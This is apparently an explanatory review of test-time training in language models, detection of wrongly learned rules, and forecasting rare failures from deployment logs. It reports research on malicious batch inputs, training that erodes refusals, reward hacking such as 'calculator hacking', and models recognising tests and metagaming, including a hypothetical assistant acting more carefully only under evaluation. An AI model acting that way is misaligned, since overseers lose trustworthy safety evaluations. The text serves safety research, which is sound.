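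### Contaminated batches

An unadapted model processes each input separately, so a malicious input can affect only its own prediction. With test-time adaptation, all inputs in a batch share the same statistics and contribute to the same update, so a few malicious inputs can change the predictions on other people's ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this for six adaptation methods on several benchmarks in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*.

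They also examined two countermeasures and describe a trade-off between usefulness and security. The blended mean shows why such a trade-off is hard to avoid. If N is 16 and the batch size is 64, the batch determines 80% of the mean. Raising N to 576 cuts the batch's influence to 10%, but the model then corrects only 10% of the new scanner's effect.

Like the adaptation methods, Rejectron processes a batch of inputs together, but it can refuse to answer on some of them. Its limit on errors holds even when an adversary chooses some of the inputs. The adaptation methods answer on every input and have no comparable guarantee.

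## What happens when language models train on their test inputs?

Language models that train on unlabelled test questions often score much higher on mathematics benchmarks, but they can get some questions wrong that they used to answer correctly. This training can also change which harmful requests a model refuses, so the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights normally stay fixed during use. In test-time training, a program adjusts the weights using a prompt or a batch of prompts before the model responds. The training signal can come from three sources.

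| Signal | Example | Does it include labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | the wording of a question | no |
| Worked examples in the prompt | three solved puzzles before an unsolved one | yes |
| The model's most common answer | "15", if six of ten attempts end in 15 | no |

Only the prompt's text and the model's own answers count as unlabelled access. A model that improves by training on worked examples has learned from labels.

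### Training on the prompt's text

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that makes the incoming prompts more predictable to the model. It minimises their perplexity,

exp(−(1/T)·Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The method trains only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

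The developer wants the correct answer to become more probable, but training for that directly would require knowing the answer. The method instead trains on the question and relies on the same weights influencing the probabilities of both. The paper reports that the perplexities of questions and answers moved in the same direction. As with the rotation task for images, a step that helps with the substitute task may not help with the real one.

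If a pharmacy's customers start asking about a new drug, a language model trained on their questions will get better at predicting the drug's name and the usual phrasing. But it can't learn from those questions whether the drug is safe with alcohol. If a customer wrongly assumes it is and writes "since it's safe with alcohol, how much can I drink?", training on that question may even make the model more likely to repeat the false claim.

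### Choosing training data for a prompt

A developer can also use a prompt to choose what else the model should train on. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) retrieved texts similar to each test input from a large index and trained models briefly on them. Training on 50 of these texts per input reduced the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of GitHub code by more than 60%. The largest of the three models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the test measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly.

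The nearest texts may all contain the same information. If a customer asks how to return a parcel and when the refund will arrive, the five closest documents could all be copies of the returns policy. SIFT, the method in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), selects data that are relevant to the prompt but not redundant, so after one copy of the policy it would favour a document about refunds. SIFT applies transductive active learning, which Hübotter and colleagues had developed to choose data for particular predictions.

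*Learning on the Job* (2025) chooses whole practice tasks for a set of target tasks and trains on them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this did better on most benchmarks than training on the model's own majority answers. Training on the practice tasks first and then on the majority answers gave the best results on every mathematics benchmark. If the practice tasks come with checked answers, the unlabelled target prompts only determine which labels the model learns from.

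### Worked examples in ARC puzzles

Test-time training of language models became well known through the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where some rule turns the first grid into the second, and then a new grid to transform by the same rule. A program can turn three solved pairs into three practice puzzles by hiding each answer in turn, and can make more by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It then trains the model on these puzzles before the model attempts the new grid.

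Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied test-time training to ARC puzzles and combined their system with another team's for a joint submission. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the separate effects of two techniques on ARC's private test set. Solving altered versions of each puzzle, reversing the alterations and taking a vote raised accuracy 2.6-fold. Fine-tuning on the worked examples raised it a further threefold. The second paper's system scored highest on the private set during a 2024 contest that limited computing power.

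Frontier models have since advanced well beyond the systems of 2024. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, and *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model. In any case, the gain from fine-tuning came from labels, since every solved pair includes its correct answer. It is not evidence that a model can learn from unlabelled questions alone.

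### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions alone. The model answers each question 64 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The program then updates the model on 32 of the answers, making those with above-average rewards more likely. This is a form of self-training with the majority answer as the pseudo-label.

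With ten answers per question, there are three typical cases:

| Type of question | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | 6 votes | 4 votes for one answer | correct |
| Misleading | 4 votes | 6 votes for one answer | wrong |
| Hard | 1 vote | 3 votes for one answer, 6 for six others | wrong |

On the manageable question, the average reward is 0.6, so each correct answer scores 0.4 above average and each wrong one 0.6 below. On the misleading question, the scores are reversed, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer.

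Suppose a test has six manageable questions, two misleading ones and two hard ones, and the model is right 46% of the time. If it trains until it always gives the rewarded answer, and the questions don't affect one another, its accuracy rises to 60%, but on four of the ten questions it now never gives the correct answer. The developer could also have reached 60% without training, by taking the majority answer to each question.

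Zuo and colleagues found larger gains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training on each benchmark's questions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
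| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority answers before training, so learning on some questions must have helped with others.

Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, so difficulty was probably not what held it back. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from about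 2,300 tokens to about 600. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so before training the model may have run out of space before giving an answer.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME to what they call a "Lucky Hit", where a wrong majority answer still produces correct rewards. In the hard question above, the six scattered wrong answers correctly receive no reward because they differ from the majority answer, which is also wrong. At the start of training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model began with an accuracy of about 13%. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing.

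### Why wrong majorities can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) better explains the effect of wrong majority votes. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to the same weights. In large batches, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong majority vote on one question does little harm unless wrong majorities on other questions push the weights in the same direction.

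If the errors are unrelated, their total grows with the square root of the number of questions, while changes that the questions have in common grow in proportion to that number. Over 256 questions, the total error grows by a factor of 16 and the common changes by a factor of 256. Reversing a random fraction ε of the correct rewards multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so with 30% reversed, the expected update is 40% as large but points the same way.

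Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on a small Qwen model. They compared the direction of each update with that of the correct update using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed about 30% of the rewards at random, but fell to −0.13 when they reversed a similar share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones in all five models they tested.

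They also trained a model for 20 steps of 256 questions each and tested it on other problems. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, while only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. Over all of MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

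The method is expected to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when the model trains on the same questions repeatedly and errors accumulate. Such repetition is common in test-time training, because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer.

### How many questions get worse

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's accuracy on individual questions during this kind of training. The model trained on each set of questions for 30 or 60 passes, in batches of eight. They called a question "degraded" if the model was initially right at least half the time and its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and "learned" if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Overall, 21.6% of questions were degraded and 0.7% were learned, while 44.5%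 were reliably right throughout.

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 20.6 → 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Average accuracy rose in every row, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses. But the comparison of degraded and learned questions exaggerates the harm, because a question that falls from 90% to 65% counts as degraded, while one that rises from 20% to 100% doesn't count as learned.

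The figures in the top row are also hard to reconcile. Even with the most favourable assumptions, the reported categories and the average loss on degraded questions imply an accuracy of about 45%, not 52.1%. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of how many questions get worse than of the fact that some do.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels. The majority answer to many questions changes often early in training and then settles, and by the time it settles the correct answer has often disappeared. Their method gives smaller rewards while the majority is unstable, gives some reward to common minority answers, and often skips questions that were once contested and now have a dominant answer. It reduced the share of MATH-500 questions on which the Llama model got worse, counting smaller declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%. But without labels, a settled majority answer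 looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### An early race between answers

The outcome for a question can depend on luck. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. With random tie-breaking, the wrong answer is rewarded 27% of the time with ten samples and 5% of the time with 64.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often such accidents decide the final answer. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the probability that the second most likely answer wins is approximately

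1 − Φ(g/(σ√η)),

where g is the initial gap between the two scores, σ measures the noise in the votes, η is the size of each training step, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In one of their examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Steps a quarter of the size would reduce this to about 15%. In a real network, updating one answer also changes the scores of the others, which can shift the odds towards either leader.

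Three models were trained on multiple-choice questions, and a question counted as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the leading answer on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

More samples and smaller steps make the model more likely to settle on the answer it initially favoured, which helps only if that answer is correct. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by limited sampling from errors that arise because the model's most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that the second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside information, and their method addresses only the first.

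*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding a majority only when it is strong, and using weaker votes mainly to rule out answers. This avoids rewarding a leading answer that has few votes, like the wrong answer that got three of the ten votes on the hard question. The method doesn't help if nine of the ten answers share the same mistake.

### When every question gets the same answer

The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can maximise it by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this happening to a small Qwen model after 846 training steps on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and still earned the full reward.

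*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines when three Qwen models trained on mathematics problems with majority votes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe early success followed by collapse, but they found that small datasets prevent the collapse, and they consider test-time training a safe application. A small dataset may stop a model from giving the same answer to every question, but the model could still lose answers it previously got right. Lin and colleagues found losses on sets of 30 to 500 questions.

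### Effects on refusals

Deployment prompts include requests that a model should refuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what majority-vote training does to refusals in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics questions, either alone or mixed with harmful requests, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. These are some of the rates before and after training:

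| Model and set of harmful requests | Mathematics only | Mixed with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 36% → 38% | 36% → 2% |
| Qwen-1.5B, Llama Artifacts | 76% → 77% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-3B, WildJailbreak | 35% → 5% | 35% → 16% |
| Llama-8B, Llama Artifacts | 90% → 92% | 90% → 88% |

Training on mathematics alone usually made little difference, though the third row shows one large exception. Mixed training tended to strengthen whatever the model already did most often, and it strengthened refusal more reliably than compliance. Khattar and colleagues attribute this difference to the way the program counts votes. It compares the ends of the responses, which tend to be more alike among refusals than among harmful answers.

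A lower compliance rate sometimes came with lower accuracy in mathematics. Training on mathematics alone raised Llama-3B's accuracy on AMC from 22.0% to 31.5%, but when harmful requests were added, its accuracy was between 18.1% and 21.7%, depending on the set. In the training records, models reused stock phrases for many different mathematics questions. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the model responding to everything in much the same way.

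When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary requests instead of harmful ones, all three models they report on still became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They attribute this to the training rewarding instruction-following in general. An attacker could weaken refusals further with prompts designed to do so, and simple filters were not enough to prevent the damage.

### Safety evaluations made before release

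Evaluators who test a model's safety before release assume that people will use the same model they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails if the model's weights change during use. Later updates alter the same weights that encode refusals, so a model can forget its safety training just as it can forget old skills.

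The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Conversations with security researchers could teach it more about exploiting software flaws than it knew when evaluators tested it. If people who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, it could gradually refuse less. It could also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and be more careful only then.

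The essay reports no experiments and acknowledges that frontier models don't yet learn continually from their users. Khattar and colleagues' experiments support part of the argument by showing that ordinary prompts can weaken refusals without an attack. But their models were small and learned from majority votes, not from users' reactions, so the experiments don't show how quickly a large commercial model would change.

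The essay proposes remedies such as logging what a model learns, keeping safety behaviour in a part of the model that updates can't alter, and retesting the model when it differs too much from the evaluated version. But a model that learns from every interaction may also learn from these repeated tests.

Rare failures also make repeated testing laborious, because detecting them takes many prompts. By the rule of three, 10,000 prompts without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, but only for the weights that produced those responses. A model that updates every day would need another 10,000 prompts each day to maintain that bound, and an update that introduced a failure on one prompt in a million would still probably pass. Restoring the original weights after each task would stop changes from accumulating, but users would still get answers from a temporary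 version that evaluators had not tested.

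## Can unlabelled inputs reveal that a model learned the wrong rule?

Unlabelled inputs can reveal that more than one rule fits the training data, because rules that agree on every training example may give different predictions on some deployment inputs. Unlabelled inputs can't show which rule is right, but labelling a few of the inputs where the rules disagree often can. This works well only when such inputs are common.

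### Two rules that fit the same photographs

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based only on the background would both label every photograph correctly. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because several rules fit the training labels equally well.

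A labelled test set from the same source doesn't help, because the two rules agree there too. They differ only on photographs like one of a cow on a beach. Ordinary training tends to find the simpler rule (simplicity bias), and grass may be easier to recognise than a cow.

Similarly, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

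*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model can be confidently wrong when it has learned a misleading cue. Labelling only the inputs the model is unsure about may therefore not expose the wrong rule.

### Training two heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. The training objective is

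Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_balance(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i, the middle sum covers every pair of heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. L_label is the usual classification loss on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit them.

L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on a pool of unlabelled deployment inputs. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

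Σ p(a, b)·log[p(a, b)/(p(a)·p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of the pool on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, p(a) is the share on which the first answers a, and p(b) is the share on which the second answers b. Suppose the pool contains 25 photographs each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head agree on 50 of the 100, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two background heads always agree, and their mutual information is 0.69.

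Maximising disagreement wouldn't be enough, because a head that gave the opposite of the background head's answer on all 100 photographs would still depend only on the background. The objective penalises such a head as heavily as a copy, because its mutual information with the background head is also 0.69.

L_balance rules out another trivial solution, in which a head calls every photograph in the pool a cow and so has no mutual information with any other head. It penalises heads whose answers occur in very different proportions from those the developer expects, such as the proportions in the training labels.

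The developer then labels a few pool inputs and keeps the head that gets the most right. Labelling the inputs on which the heads differ most is the most efficient choice, and one label, for a cow on sand, could be enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) traces this idea to a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which requests an input's label only if the rules remaining in the version space disagree on it. DivDis replaces the version space with a few heads and uses a label to resolve their disagreement, whereas Rejectron would refuse to answer.

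A person can sometimes choose the right head without new labels. In one task, each input combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck. Heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew the purpose of the task could choose between them.

### How well DivDis works

Lee and colleagues removed every exception to a misleading cue from the training sets of several benchmarks. In the bird task, waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds over land. The middle column shows the better result from two established methods for improving accuracy on small groups.

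| Task (misleading cue) | Ordinary training | Better established method | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Contradiction between sentences (words such as "never") | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

The established methods give more weight to exceptions, but this training data had none, and the methods didn't use the unlabelled pool. Two ordinary networks trained separately on the bird images are a more informative comparison. Choosing the better one with a few labels gave only 36.0% accuracy on the worst group, so most of DivDis's gain came from forcing the heads to make different predictions.

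The gain on the chest X-rays was small. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 71.7% to 73.7%. Lee and colleagues also chose the pool so that X-rays with and without a drain were equally common, which requires knowing the misleading cue in advance.

### Training a second network against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. It trains the first in the usual way. The second has to fit the same labels while also minimising a penalty on each pool input,

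−log[p₁·(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)·p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "cow". If the first network gives 99%, the penalty is 3.9 if the second also gives 99%, but only 0.02 if it gives 1%. D-BAT therefore favours opposite answers on every pool input, while DivDis favours unrelated ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two features that predict the label equally well in training. If the first network uses only one feature, and the pool contains combinations of the features that never occurred in training, the second network will use only the other feature.

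One test of D-BAT used coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, but the colours were random in the test. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better D-BAT network reached 90.2%. On the tumour images from the WILDS comparison, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. DivDis reached 90.4% on the tumour images. On photographs of everyday objects, D-BAT's gain was within the variation between training runs.

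D-BAT can also learn a new shortcut. Suppose all the pool photographs come from a new camera. The second network could apply the background rule to photographs from the old camera and reverse it for photographs from the new one. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first network on every pool photograph without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when distinguishing training inputs from pool inputs is easier than learning a different feature.

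### How many pool inputs separate the rules

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods with the published code and found that the results depend heavily on the unlabelled pool. Suppose the first network has learned the background rule. If the pool contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule contradicts the background rule on every photograph, as D-BAT requires. But if half the pool is cows on grass and camels on sand, D-BAT also pushes the second network to mislabel those, which contradicts the training labels. DivDis works best with this second pool, because the two rules agree on exactly half of its photographs.

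They varied the pool in a task where the classifier had to recognise hair colour and gender was the misleading cue. They used a version of DivDis that finds one rule at a time, like D-BAT. The figures are average accuracy in percent:

| Share of the pool that separates the rules | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 50% | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0% | 74.6 | 73.2 |

With the digits and vehicles, a less suitable pool of unlabelled inputs lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell towards chance for both methods as the share of inputs that separated the rules fell from 50% towards zero. Adjusting the weight on disagreement did not make up for a poor pool.

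DivDis has a problem when only a very small share of the pool separates the animal rule from the background rule. If that share is 0.1%, heads that follow the two rules have a mutual information of 0.685, compared with 0.693 for identical heads. Finding the animal rule therefore barely improves the objective, and two heads that differ over something irrelevant in many photographs would score better.

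The mix of inputs also matters in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels for unlabelled inputs. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) found that the strong model gains noticeably less when exceptions to a misleading cue are much more or much less common in the labelled data than in the unlabelled data.

### An agent that runs past the coin

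An agent can also learn the wrong rule, such as a wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game where the agent must avoid monsters and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could miss it and run to the end.

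More varied training data can prevent a model from learning the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. This training uses rewards, which serve as labels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal without any rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at an image typical of each candidate and chose the coin. They then tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

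| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

The agent that always moves right gets many coins because they are in its path, so a 16-point improvement over it is larger than it looks. ACE also turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. But the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. There is no comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

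Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, ran the test, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't rerun the test from the paper. The test was also a favourable case, because the coin was placed at random, so most levels probably separated the two goals, and anyone could see which goal was intended.

### When the right rule is not among those found

A person can choose the right rule only if the method has found it. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label in training. With four heads, DivDis learned to use the handwritten digit with 99.4% accuracy. Its best head for the vehicle reached only 53.4%, barely better than guessing, although a network trained specifically on the vehicles reached 68.7%.

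Training more heads to learn more rules is not a reliable solution. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two rules in their tests, and they prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For example, there are seven ways to label a pool of four photographs such that any two labellings agree on at most two photographs and none gets more than two right. For a pool of 1,024, there are 2,047 labellings that agree with each other, and with the correct labels, on at most half the photographs. A developer could therefore collect two thousand very different rules without finding one that does better than guessing.

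Pretraining matters more. On the group of bird images it classified least accurately, DivDis reached 81.3% accuracy with a network pretrained on ImageNet and 28.9% with one trained from scratch. The first figure is close to the result Lee and colleagues reported. No model was best on both of the benchmarks used to compare them, and the second-best model was typically 10 to 20 percentage points behind.

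Choosing the right rule can be hard even when it is among the candidates. Suppose developers train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, on comparisons in which the correct answer was always also the more convincing one. "Prefer correct answers" and "prefer convincing answers" both fit the data. The developers can collect many answers on which the two rules disagree, but a rater who can't recognise a convincing mistake can't tell which rule is right.

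### Separating inputs in a pool of 10,000

The pool must also contain inputs for which the rules give different outputs. The table shows how many such inputs a random pool of 10,000 would contain, and how many randomly chosen inputs from the pool an expert would have to label for a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

| Share of deployment inputs that separate the rules | Expected number in the pool | Chance of none | Random labels needed |
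|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | practically zero | 29 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% | about 2,600 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | usually none to find |

If the right and wrong rules disagree on 10% of inputs, even random labelling needs few labels to tell them apart. If they disagree on only 0.1%, or ten inputs in a pool of 10,000, two heads that had each learned one of the rules would pick out all ten by disagreeing on them, and one label might be enough to decide between the heads. But the heads first have to learn those rules from a pool in which the other 9,990 inputs provide no evidence of a difference.

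If only 0.001% of inputs separate the two rules, nine pools out of ten contain no such input. In those pools the rules agree on every input, so the developer couldn't tell them apart by adding more heads or even by labelling the whole pool. A much larger log would contain some separating inputs, but the developer would still have to find them.

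## Can a log of deployment inputs expose rare failures?

A log of past deployment inputs can expose failures that occur a few times in 100,000 conversations, and OpenAI has used such logs to forecast how often new models would misbehave. If a failure occurs only once in a million conversations, developers need either a much larger log or a way to extrapolate from the one they have. Such forecasts are often right to within a factor of ten, but only if the developers' existing inputs contain some sign of the failure.

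### Log size and false alarms

Suppose one deployment input in a million triggers a dangerous answer. If inputs arrive independently, a log of one million inputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one trigger, and a log of three million has a 95% chance. But triggers may come in bursts, for example when one user sends many versions of the same request, and even a very large log may contain no triggers if it misses the burst.

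Developers also have to recognise the dangerous answer. One person working full time would need about eight years to read a million answers at a minute each, so developers usually have another language model judge them. Suppose one input in a million produces a true failure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms per million inputs, which a person can check in two hours. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it raises about 10,000, which take about a month to check.

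The judge may also miss failures. If it recognises only half of them, the log must contain six million inputs instead of three million for a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

A developer can reduce the number of false alarms by searching where failures are more common. OpenAI had language models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. At the same false-alarm rate, there would be about 50 false alarms for each true failure instead of 100. But this search misses failures that users don't notice, such as a wrong dose in a friendly and confident answer.

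### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also use a log of one model's conversations to test its successor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they later measured with the same graders.

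The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

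The researchers made the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the data on its behaviour. Across three releases, they compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which the company selects because earlier models failed on them. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, for which they produced no failures from any model.

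Replay did less well against a forecast that assumed no change. On the measure chosen in advance, it was better for 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and its forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors in this test came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

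Replay can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find other failures.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in this log, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, they could therefore rule out new failures at or above that rate. A failure with a rate of one in a million would have about a 50% chance of not occurring in the log, and practically no chance of occurring ten times.

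### Do models recognise tests?

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Replayed conversations may avoid this problem because they come from real users.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of each task and asked it whether the task came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or score its work.

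| Source of the task | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

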